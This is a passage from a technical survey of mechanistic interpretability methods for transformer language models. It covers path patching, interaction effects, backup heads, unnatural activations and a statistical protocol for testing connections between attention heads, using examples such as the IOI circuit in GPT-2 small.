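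In larger models, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used separate query and value tests on prompts about boxes. Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, someone swaps the contents, and the model has to say what is in Box R. Working back from the answer in Gemma-2-9B, they found a chain of four groups of heads:

- heads at the last position that retrieve the object
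- heads that tell them where to look, through their queries
- heads that supply those with the updated location, through their values
- heads that read the swap and act on the queries of the preceding group

Only 38 of the model's 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size.

The search kept a fixed number of heads at each stage, from 50 near the output to 10 near the input, even if their effects were small. Pruning later removed a whole fifth group, so being on the original list was weak evidence that a head mattered. The path-patching tests covered queries and values but not keys. Oh and Demberg's other experiments indicated that, in the two Llama models, key vectors carry most of the information about which object belongs to which box, so testing the path through the keys would have been especially useful there.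 The same backward search can be automated, and *APP* (2025) sets a stricter threshold for senders further from the receiver.

### Testing a whole set of paths

Wang and colleagues changed one connection at a time and looked for a drop in performance. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to explanations involving many connections. A researcher lists the paths that are supposed to produce a behaviour and feeds the contrast prompt into all the others. If the list is right, the output should stay the same.

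To do this, they give every path its own copy of the input. Suppose a network has two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and each adds its output to a residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output, so the researcher can label the copies separately:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Setting $x_3$ to the contrast input and the other three to the clean input changes only the path through both layers. The second layer receives altered output from the first, but the first layer's direct contribution to the final output stays clean. In this scheme, Wang and colleagues' test checks the hypothesis that one connection is unimportant. A large change in the logit difference would contradict that hypothesis.

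Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure success by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average}\,\lvert \text{loss}_{\text{patched}} - \text{loss}_{\text{original}} \rvert}{\text{average}\,\lvert \text{loss}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{loss}_{\text{original}} \rvert}$$

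In the baseline run, every path through the heads under study receives the contrast input. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents increases on some tokens from cancelling decreases on others.

They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. The model has no feed-forward networks, so a direct path between two heads has nothing in between. Heads 1.5 and 1.6, in the second layer, behaved like induction heads, and head 0.0 attended to the previous token.

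The standard account makes a definite claim about each of an induction head's inputs. In the earlier "Mary Smith" example, the query should depend only on the second "Mary", the value only on "Smith", and the key at "Smith" only on what the previous-token head wrote there. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested these claims on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts. They then revised the account to include other first-layer heads, which can pass on a processed copy of the same token:

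| Account | Values | Queries | Keys | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With other first-layer heads | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

The standard account as a whole explained little more than a quarter of the behaviour, although each of its parts explained about half or more. The revision improved the explanation of the values and queries much more than that of the keys. This suggested that the keys also use earlier words, so that the heads can match a phrase and not just a single token. Allowing the queries and keys to draw on the last three tokens raised the total explained to 55.2%.

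Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examined the tokens where the account still failed and noticed that head 1.5 also promotes words that tend to recur in a text, whatever precedes them. Adding the paths needed for this behavior raised the total to 73.5%. The gain is meaningful because the list of paths remained fairly short, whereas a list that includes every path scores 100% by definition.

A high score shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but the list may be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that decide an output by majority vote. If there are five, a list containing any three of them will score 100%, although the model uses all five.

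The result also depends on the contrast. In another experiment, GPT-2 small completed prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-" with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 reduced this to 82.5%, but using a contrast prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. Head 5.6 may help the model detect that a number should come next, and a contrast prompt that also contains a number cannot reveal that effect.

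### Leaving the other heads free

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, used a variant that lets the other heads change instead of holding them at their clean outputs. They replaced the sender's output with its contrast value and saved the receiver's altered output. They then put only that output into a second clean run and calculated the noising score from activation patching on that run.

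Nguyen and colleagues' score measures how much the sender affects the answer through the receiver by any route. Suppose head M copies the sender A, and the receiver B reads M but not A. Changing A changes B, so their score can be positive. Wang and colleagues' test gives zero, because M keeps its clean output. If B instead adds A's signal and subtracts M's, the two changes cancel when M is free to respond, so only Wang and colleagues' test, which holds M fixed, detects that B reads A.

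Nguyen and colleagues replace the receiver's whole output, so their score also cannot distinguish between its queries, keys and values. The score cannot be large unless the receiver has a large effect on the answer, so a strong link to a receiver with little effect will rank low. This second limitation applies to any version of path patching that measures the effect on the answer, including the original.

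The prompts contain facts and rules, with worked examples that show the model how to reason step by step. Nguyen and colleagues found that models were least certain when deciding which fact to use next, whether to stop selecting facts, and which rule to apply. For each of these decisions, they wrote pairs of prompts of equal length that call for different choices, for instance by changing a fact or swapping the content of two rules. They used activation patching to score every head in five models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, then tested connections among the highest-scoring heads.

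In all five models, the heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers than the heads active when the model made a decision. Patching about 3% of the heads (30 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B) restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing facts and rules, and roughly 60 to 85% of it for deciding when to stop. The reading heads mostly had weaker effects, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to several heads carrying the same information. Among the strongest connections in Llama-3.1-8B, information about a rule's conditions went from head 10.2 to head 14.23 and from head 12.3 to head 13.4. Head 17.24 took part in choosing both facts and rules.

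Nguyen and colleagues then set the outputs of the most important heads for all three decisions to zero. Accuracy on individual reasoning steps fell almost to nothing, while removing random heads from the same layers did much less damage. This is good evidence that the heads matter for this kind of reasoning, although they note that setting outputs to zero can also disrupt a model by putting it in an unusual state. It is not evidence for the individual connections, because removing a head affects every component that uses its output.

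*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) takes a similar approach but tracks only the receivers' attention patterns. Its experiments patch the output of earlier attention layers, then hold the attention patterns of selected later heads at their unpatched values. The reverse experiment inserts the altered patterns into an otherwise unpatched run. These patterns accounted for a substantial part of the earlier layers' effect on the answer. This method measures influence through queries and keys but not through values, and the change may have passed through other heads before reaching the receivers.

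Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the links in their diagrams as causal dependencies, not verified direct paths. For example, any of the 96 heads in layers 11 to 13 could have relayed the change from head 10.2 to head 14.23. Repeating the test with those heads held at their clean outputs would show whether 10.2 affects 14.23 without them.

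## When patching gives a misleading answer

Head 9.6 is one of the three main name movers in the IOI circuit, and it copies the right name to the end of the prompt. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues put its contrast output into the clean run, the logit difference rose by 0.47 on average, which made the head look harmful and ranked it 142nd out of 144. The measurement was correct, but later parts of the model respond when 9.6 changes, and here their response more than makes up for the loss of its contribution.

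### The interaction effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising result the pure effect, because everything that bypasses the head keeps its contrast value:

$$\text{pure effect} = \text{LD}_{\text{denoised}} - \text{LD}_{\text{contrast}}$$

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{noised}}$$

The gap between them is the interaction effect, which takes four forward passes to compute:

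$$\text{interaction} = \text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{noised}} - \text{LD}_{\text{denoised}} + \text{LD}_{\text{contrast}}$$

Noising therefore measures the pure effect plus the interaction. For name mover 9.9, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts with three unrelated names in the contrast prompt, the sum is

$$2.575 + (-2.281) = 0.294$$

Patching head 9.9's clean output into a contrast run adds more than 2.5 logits in favour of the correct name, but removing that output from a clean run reduces the correct name's advantage by less than a third of a logit. The table gives the same two effects for other heads, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

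| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 10.7 | lowers the right name | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

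A "pure" effect can understate a head's importance. Denoising shows almost no effect for heads 5.5 and 8.6, although the circuit depends on both. If the contrast prompt is about Alice, Tom and Sarah, restoring 5.5 may steer the name movers, but they have no "Mary" to copy. The clean output of 9.9 already contains "Mary", so restoring it works regardless of the contrast prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore advise reporting the interaction rather than trying to remove it, since a large interaction indicates that the head's effect depends on the prompt or on other heads. Anyone who patches in both directions already has the four numbers needed to calculate it.

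They also proved what controls its size:

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_{\text{head}}^\top \, \bar{H} \, \delta_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\delta_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the change in everything else in the residual stream at that point, and $\bar{H}$ is an average of the second derivatives of the logit difference. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the later layers respond linearly to both changes.

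Prompts that differ less should therefore give smaller interactions, and the rankings mostly fit this. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically on subject-verb agreement, where the contrast prompt changes one word from singular to plural (rank correlation 0.996). The correlation was 0.60 on a gender-bias task and 0.51 on a task where the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt. The latter is about the same as for IOI with unrelated names. Correlations for IOI and the year task were lower in larger models, as low as 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

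Researchers often check patching methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, where they know the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method can pass this kind of check without being tried on a case that has interactions.

### Removing every head costs less than removing the circuit

Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68, and had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. An analyst who divided the first drop by the second would conclude that the circuit accounts for 129% of the attention heads' contribution to the task.

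The explanation lies in the other 118 heads. While the circuit is intact they help a little, and replacing them costs 1.44. Once the circuit is gone they push towards the wrong name, so replacing them gains 1.08. The swing of 2.52 between these two effects is the interaction between the circuit and the rest, and apart from rounding the total is

$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 \approx 3.68$$

Scores for single heads cannot predict the 2.52, because it appears only when both groups change together. The same applies to feed-forward networks. On the year task, removing the network in layer 1 worsened the result by 0.37 and removing the one in layer 2 worsened it by 0.52, but removing both worsened it by 1.11.

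### Backup heads

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight documented backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution to it, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

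The growth in the backups' contribution might still be a side effect. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but froze the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. The logit difference dropped by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounted for some of the repair.

The label "backup" covers heads that behave quite differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared each head's noising effect before and after replacing the name movers. The effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 for head 10.2 and from −0.36 to 0.24 for head 11.2, which stopped hurting and began to help. Head 11.2 alone accounts for more than half of the combined change across the eight heads. Three others (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) barely changed, although they copy names much as the name movers do.

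The largest reported change was in head 10.7, which is not one of the eight backup heads. This head normally lowers the logit of the correct name, but its effect went from −1.25 to 0.27 when the name movers were removed. That change of about 1.5 is larger than the changes in the eight backup heads combined. Much of what looks like backup heads compensating is therefore head 10.7 no longer lowering the correct name's logit.

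This alone can make a real connection look negligible. Suppose an experiment alters 9.9's query so much that 9.9 writes exactly what it writes in the contrast run. The loss measured at the logits would still average only 0.29, however completely the sender controls 9.9.

An experimenter can expose an effect hidden by later compensation in three ways. The first is to measure the change at the receiver, before anything later can compensate. The second is to hold the later heads at their clean outputs, as Wang and colleagues did when they patched the direct path from each head to the logits. In that test, patching head 9.6 sharply lowered the logit difference, the opposite of its noising result. The third is to patch the paths into all the name movers at once, so that none remains intact to compensate for another.

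### Testing heads together

There are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and more than 400 million pairs of connections, not counting groups of three. Recent methods try to find the combinations that matter without testing every one.

Gong and colleagues start from a group of heads already known to matter, such as the name movers. Their method, CoAx, measures the effect of removing each of the other heads, first with the known group present and then with it removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. They proved that the second measurement can be necessary, because a score computed from one head at a time in the intact model can be the same for a perfectly dormant backup head and an irrelevant one.

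On the IOI task, CoAx ranked a randomly chosen documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. This result depended on which group of heads was removed. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the figure fell to 40%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

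The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. In eleven of twelve further tests on four kinds of head, CoAx scores agreed in direction with measured repair, but the average rank correlation across the twelve was only 0.12. CoAx also requires the user to supply the first group, which a patching survey may already have missed.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) patches a set of heads while holding a varying selection of later heads at their clean values. With ordinary noising in GPT-2 small, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14, though the name movers should score higher in an account of the intact model. Holding later heads fixed changed the scores to 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

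Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues also trained a search procedure, JuntaLearner, to find sets of heads with large joint effects. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them. They scored each method by how much patching small sets of the heads it found reduced performance. Over five tasks in three models, JuntaLearner's default settings averaged 0.65, about the same as ordinary noising of one head at a time (0.64). Settings chosen separately for each task averaged 0.67, but the researchers chose those settings using the same scores they report. The clearer gain was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training took about 15 minutes and exact noising took 97. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed during training lowered the scores for GPT-2 small and Llama. It helped only on Qwen3-1.7B, and only in finding heads specific to one task.

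Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) found similarly modest gains in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*. They looked for the set of heads whose attention weights, when swapped together, most changed a measure of gender bias. In GPT-2 Medium, choosing the tenth of the heads with the highest individual scores gave an effect of 0.191. A greedy search, which retests all the remaining heads after each choice, reached 0.208. A gradient-based search reached 0.203 in less than two minutes, compared with about six hours for the greedy search. But on one of two datasets in Llama-3.2-1B, again with a tenth of the heads, the gradient-based search found a worse set than ranking heads individually (0.366 against 0.450).

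Single-head scores are often a reasonable way to pick a set of heads that matters. They are much less reliable for showing that a particular head or connection does not matter, so joint tests are worth running before drawing that conclusion.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Patching can produce a combination of activations that no ordinary prompt would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from one point on the edge and the second from another can produce a point outside the circle, at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre.

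The three interventions tested act on directions or learned features within an activation, and all three produced activations outside the natural range. The tests did not include swapping a whole head's output, so these results don't establish how far that swap takes a model from its usual states.

Being outside the range is harmless if no later component reads the difference. It becomes a problem when the patch switches on a part of the network that is silent on real inputs. One of Grant and colleagues' examples has a unit that receives four numbers and computes

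$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network sorts inputs into classes A and B. On every natural input the sum inside the brackets is zero or negative, so the unit stays off and other units identify class A. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to a class B input, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The sum becomes 0.5, the unit switches on, and the network answers "A". The unit plays no part in recognising natural class A inputs, but the experiment makes it look as if it does. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched activation back into the natural range for class A, the patch no longer changed the answer.

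An unnatural activation can also have no visible effect in one context but change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations depart from natural ones and repeating the intervention in other contexts, though nobody can test every context. They also train interventions to keep patched activations closer to natural ones, which lowers the risk but does not remove it.

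For a connection between two heads, researchers can directly check whether the patched query, key or value is similar to those the receiving head produces on many ordinary prompts. If it isn't, using a contrast prompt that differs less from the original may make it so.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether these problems matter depends on the claim being made. Removing all the name movers puts GPT-2 small in a state that ordinary prompts may never produce. This is a fair way to learn how the model responds to damage, but if a head becomes active only after the removal, that is weak evidence that it helps to answer ordinary prompts.

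### The contrast prompt and the sample

A contrast prompt closer to the original reduces interactions and unnatural states, but it can hide heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead of using three unrelated ones, all four induction heads fell out of the top 26 in the noising ranking, including head 5.5, which had ranked second. A prompt with swapped names still contains a repeated name, so the output of a head that signals repetition changes less. The closer contrast therefore missed part of the mechanism, and an experimenter would need to run both contrasts to notice.

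Effects also vary widely between prompts of the same type. The noising effect of head 9.9 averages 0.294, and the confidence interval that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 0.60. If the effects followed a bell curve, removing head 9.9 would help the model on roughly three prompts in ten. The average over 1,000 pairs is precise but describes few individual prompts well.

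Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found the same for connections. They computed exact patching scores for every connection in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, and the scores varied strongly from prompt to prompt. Methods that search for whole circuits add more noise, since they usually approximate the scores with gradients, and small differences in score can determine whether they keep or drop a connection. When Méloux and colleagues repeated such searches on 100 resampled datasets, on paraphrased prompts and with different contrasts and settings, the circuits changed under nearly every variation.

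Exact patching of a single connection avoids the approximation and the cut-off, but the effect can still vary between prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling the prompts and reporting how stable the result is. For one connection, that means reporting the spread of the effect and the share of prompts on which it has the opposite sign. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee that a circuit would stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

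### Different connections, same score

Even stable, carefully measured scores may not single out one set of connections. The blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which noising and denoising, both inside and outside a proposed circuit, picked out one set of components as the best explanation. But several versions of that circuit with the same components and different connections all scored the same, probably because the patches replaced the components' outputs, which don't depend on which connections a diagram includes.

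Patching individual connections avoids that problem but has another. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters a copying task in which the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They drew the words from groups ranging from rarer to more common, plus a mixed group, and searched for a circuit three times in each group. The search removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal makes little difference.

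The 75 circuits had noticeably different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same group of words also gave different connections. The differences between circuits are therefore weak evidence that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. If two routes can do the same job, the search may discard either one, and a tiny difference in the data can determine which.

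Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether their methods could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the methods did detect it. Real differences also occur in larger models. The same paper reports that other researchers found systematically different circuits for different IOI sentence templates.

When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search did not select. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit diagram can therefore pass such a test even if the connections it shows would fail on their own.

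Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that appear in most repeated searches and testing each circuit on the other groups of inputs. The model may still use connections that are missing from a published circuit.

### When a correct score and a correct patch disagree

An observational score can rank a connection near the top when path patching finds no effect on the answer. Common input to both heads could explain this, but the connection could also be real. A backup may hide its effect, its effects on different prompts may cancel out, or the contrast prompt may barely change the sender's output, even though that output varies widely across the recorded prompts.

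A connection can also have a low score and a large patching effect. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so any part of head 5.5's output that encodes only the fact that a name has occurred twice is the same in all the recordings and cannot predict anything. Patching from a contrast prompt with three unrelated names removes that signal and makes the model's answer worse. Two senders that matter only in combination, like the inputs of the exclusive-or network, can also have low scores and large patching effects. An unnatural activation can produce the same result, which is worse because the effect then comes from a route that the model never uses on real text.

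Two methods can identify backup heads about equally well and still select heads whose removal has different effects. Gong and colleagues found that a score for heads that are active together identified the documented backups almost as well as CoAx did (93% against 94%). They then removed the name movers along with the eight heads each method ranked highest, and compared the damage with that from removing the name movers and the documented backups. The difference was 0.99 logits for CoAx's heads, 1.79 for the co-activity score's and 1.24 for eight heads picked at random.

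## Combining the two: from statistical shortlist to tested connection

Researchers can score every connection from recordings and then patch only those with high scores. The amount of computing this saves depends on the size of the model and on the question. The experimenter should choose the prompts, thresholds and comparison groups before seeing any scores, because these choices affect how far the result can be trusted.

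### The cost of testing every connection

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads to test, or 28,512 connections through queries, keys and values. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has

$$\frac{32 \times 31}{2} \times 32 \times 32 = 507{,}904$$

pairs, which makes about 1.5 million connections.

With 200 pairs of prompts, path patching takes 200 final passes for each connection, or 5.7 million for the whole of GPT-2 small. Hardware that runs 1,000 short prompts a second would finish them in just over an hour and a half. The larger model needs 305 million passes. If it has 8 billion parameters, each pass also takes about 65 times as much arithmetic, so the same hardware would need more than seven months. Patching only one connection in twenty would cut this to about 11 days.

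An experimenter can patch every connection in GPT-2 small without a shortlist, then see which ones the scores missed. This makes the model useful for checking whether shortlists work.

A shortlist reduces only the number of final passes, which measure the effect on the answer. The pass before them covers all of a sender's receivers at once, so in the larger model it has to run only about 200,000 times, which takes less than four hours on the same hardware. An experimenter who only wants to know whether senders change receivers can test every connection this way and skip the observational score. The size of the change at the receiver can also be used to choose a shortlist, and common input cannot inflate it. An observational score is worth using only if it predicts effects on the answer better than this change does, or if recordings already exist and further passes would take a lot of compute.

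### A protocol

1. State the claim. Fix the prompts, the contrast, the recorded variables, the thresholds and the smallest effect worth reporting.
2. Divide the prompts into a scoring set, a patching set and a reserve set.
3. Record the model on the scoring set and score every connection.
4. Recompute the scores on shuffled data, discard connections that score no higher than these, and shortlist the highest of the rest.
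5. For each shortlisted connection, pick a random one between the same two layers and through the same input (queries, keys or values). Also pick a random sample of connections that missed the shortlist.
6. Path patch all of these on the patching set, and analyse the results without looking at the scores.
7. Correct for the number of connections tested.
8. Report every effect, including those near zero, with its interval and its spread across prompts. Then repeat the successful tests on the reserve set without changing any setting.

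The score should use the same quantities as the patch. Suppose the patch replaces head 7.9's output at the final "to" and measures head 9.9's query there. A score based on the average length of each head's output over the whole sentence would measure something different, so a disagreement between the score and the patch result would be hard to interpret.

The prompts used for scoring should also include the variation found in the contrast. Every clean IOI prompt repeats a name, so scores computed from these prompts alone cannot reveal a signal that only marks the repetition. Adding the contrast prompts, which have three unrelated names, makes this signal vary. But it also strengthens the common input, because the activity of every head that responds to repetition now differs between the two kinds of prompt. Computing the scores with and without the contrast prompts shows how much they depend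 on that difference.

It is better to divide the prompts by sentence template, with five of the 15 IOI templates in each set, for example, than to divide them at random. A random split will put the same templates in every set, so a peculiarity of one wording could produce both a high score and a large patching effect.

Comparing scores with those from shuffled data rules out only chance. Heads share so much input that most pairs may pass this test, so the length of the shortlist should depend on how many connections can be patched. The random connections are matched to the shortlisted ones by layer because many of the important heads on IOI prompts are in layers 7 to 9, and a score that simply favoured those layers would beat a random choice from the whole model. If the matched connections show effects as often as the shortlisted ones, the score has added nothing to what the layers alone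 would predict.

### How many prompts the patching test needs

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a patching result as an estimate of an average over a declared set of prompts and interventions. The choice of set can change the conclusion. In one test, a simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits agreed with the original 98% of the time when the experiment swapped each internal unit with probability 0.1, but 56% of the time when the probability was 0.5.

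Standard confidence intervals are valid only if the experimenter chose the number of prompts in advance. Someone who checks after 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts and stops when the result looks good will report false effects too often. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often the experimenter checks. On the IOI task, the better of two such methods needed 102 samples to establish that a 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of the clean behaviour, while a simpler method that doesn't account for how much the results vary needed 1,875.

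These intervals require scores with a fixed range, so Asiaee cuts off the patching score at 0 and 1. This has little effect on a circuit that restores nearly everything, but it could create false effects for single connections. If a patch changes the score by +0.1 on half of the prompts and −0.1 on the other half, the average change is zero. Replacing the negative values with zero raises the average to 0.05. Using a range from −1 to 1 avoids this problem.

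The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 1,600 tests, a 5% threshold becomes about 0.003%. The noising effect of head 9.9, for example, averages 0.294 with a standard deviation of about 0.60. If the average follows a bell curve, a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size takes about 44 prompt pairs at the 5% threshold and about 125 at the corrected one, less than three times as many. An effect half as large with the same spread takes four times as many pairs at either threshold. Asiaee also mentions less strict corrections, which limit the share of positive results that are false rather than the chance of getting any false positives.

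A statistically significant effect can still be too small to matter, particularly with thousands of prompts, so the protocol sets a minimum effect size in advance.

### An invented example

Suppose that 1% of the 28,512 connections in GPT-2 small are real, meaning that the model uses them on the chosen prompts. The shortlist includes 60% of the real connections and 5% of the others. Path patching then detects 90% of the real connections it tests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These percentages are made up, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

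| | Real | Not real | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connections | 285 | 28,227 | 1% |
| Shortlist | 171 | 1,411 | 11% |
| Shortlist, with a positive patching test | 154 | 14 | 92% |

The score is 12 times as likely to pick a real connection as a false one (60% versus 5%), but false connections are so much more common that only about 11% of the shortlist is real. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence, and nearly all of the confidence in the final list comes from patching.

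The shortlist also omits 114 real connections, or 40%. Patching misses another 17, so the final list contains 54% of the real connections. The missing connections are unlikely to be a random sample. For instance, senders that matter only in combination with others tend to have low scores, so a diagram drawn from the final list would under-represent them.

Patching all 28,512 connections would find 257 of the real ones and 282 false alarms. Patching those 539 again on new prompts would leave 231 real connections and about three false ones, if the errors in the two rounds were independent. When the model is small enough to patch every connection, doing so and then retesting the positives is therefore better than using the shortlist.

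The 92% also assumes that the two steps make independent errors, so that connections with misleadingly high scores are no more likely than others to pass the patching test wrongly. But a head whose output varies a lot can get high scores through common input, and replacing its output also makes a large change, which is more likely to put the model in an unnatural state. Using the same prompts for both steps would also link the errors. If 10% of the false entries on the shortlist passed the patching test instead of 1%, the final list would contain 141 of them, and only 52% of that list would be real. A stricter significance threshold would not help, because these errors do not arise by chance.

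To estimate how many real connections the shortlist misses, the experimenter patches a random sample of the low-scoring connections left off it. In the example, there are 26,930 of these, and one in 236 is real. A sample of 300 would contain one or two real connections and produce about three false alarms, so any positive result needs a second test on new prompts. Even if all 300 tests were negative, the 95% upper limit on the share of positives would be about 1%, or about 270 connections, which is more than the 171 real ones on the shortlist. It takes about 3,000 negative tests to lower the limit to 0.1%.

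The experimenter can improve the estimate by testing more of the connections that seem likely to matter, such as those just below the cut-off. To correct for this choice, the experimenter weights each result by its chance of selection in a purely random sample divided by its actual chance. Asiaee uses such weights and limits their size by drawing a fixed share of the sample at random. If that share is 70%, no weight exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

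### Four possible outcomes

Each tested connection has a high or low score, and patching either finds an effect on the answer or doesn't.

| | Effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| High score | The model probably uses the connection, but common input may explain most of the score | Common input, an indirect route, a backup head, effects that cancel, or a contrast that barely changes the sender |
| Low score | A signal that is constant in the recordings, senders that matter only together, a poor summary of the heads' outputs, or an unnatural activation | The connection probably doesn't matter on these prompts, or both methods missed it |

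A high score together with an effect is easy to overinterpret. Two heads with strong common input and a weak connection will have a high score and a small effect, so the score does not measure the connection's strength. The effect also does not show what the connection does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to state what operation they think a component performs, then predict which later quantities should change and which should not. Wang and colleagues provided a good example when they reversed the name signal and the position signal separately in the IOI circuit.

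When the statistical score is high but patching doesn't change the model's answer, the next step is to check whether path patching changed the receiver's queries, keys or values. If they changed, a later component may be compensating. Otherwise, the experimenter can repeat the test with the other heads free to respond. A change in the receiver then points to an indirect route, and no change suggests common input, provided that the contrast altered the sender's output.

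Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that tested for this kind of compensation. Researchers briefly silenced an area that prepares movements in one half of the brain, and its activity soon returned to its normal pattern. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period, which indicates that each half could restore the other. The equivalent test for attention heads is to patch a connection alone, then together with its suspected backup.

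If a patch has an effect despite a low score, the recordings may explain why the score was low. The experimenter should check whether the sender's output varied across the scoring set, and whether the score rises after conditioning on another sender. If neither explains the result, the patch may have disrupted the model, and comparing the patched query, key or value with ordinary ones can help detect this. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops the birds from singing, but after permanent damage to the same region they recover their song. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions that depend on it.

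Most connections will have a low score and no measured effect from patching. An explanation of these prompts can leave them out, but they may still be used, because both methods miss a signal that stays the same across the recordings and the contrast prompts. Both can also miss a connection whose effect changes sign from prompt to prompt, if the score is linear and the patching result is an average.

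### Randomising the sender

Observational scores and patching can also be combined into a single measurement, by randomising the sender's output through patching and then computing an information measure on the results. On each prompt, the experimenter replaces the sender's output with the one it produced on another prompt, chosen at random from the same template. The null test for observational scores shuffles outputs in the same way but only uses them to recompute the score, whereas this method puts them back into the model, so the receiver responds to them. Since the inserted output is unrelated to the current prompt, common input cannot explain a statistical link between it and the receiver's output.

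Ay and Polani define information flow as the mutual information between A and B when an experimenter sets A at random, using each value as often as it occurs in the recordings:

$$I(A \to B) = \sum_{a} p(a) \sum_{b} p(b \mid \operatorname{do}(a)) \log_2 \frac{p(b \mid \operatorname{do}(a))}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(b \mid \operatorname{do}(a'))}$$

Here $\operatorname{do}(a)$ means that the experimenter sets A to $a$, regardless of A's normal inputs. In the three small networks from the discussion of causation, the measure correctly gives zero for common input and 1 bit for copying. But it also gives zero for exclusive-or, because B equals 1 with probability 1/2 whatever value A has.

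A second version of their measure also sets C, then draws A from the values it would take given that C. For exclusive-or, this gives the correct 1 bit. In the copying network, setting C leaves A only one possible value, so the flow from A to B is zero. In a transformer, this version gives zero for every connection if C is the full state before the sender's layer, just as conditional scores do. Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, later proposed a different measure. He argued that conditioning often misrepresents causal flow because it uses information that does not belong to the channel.

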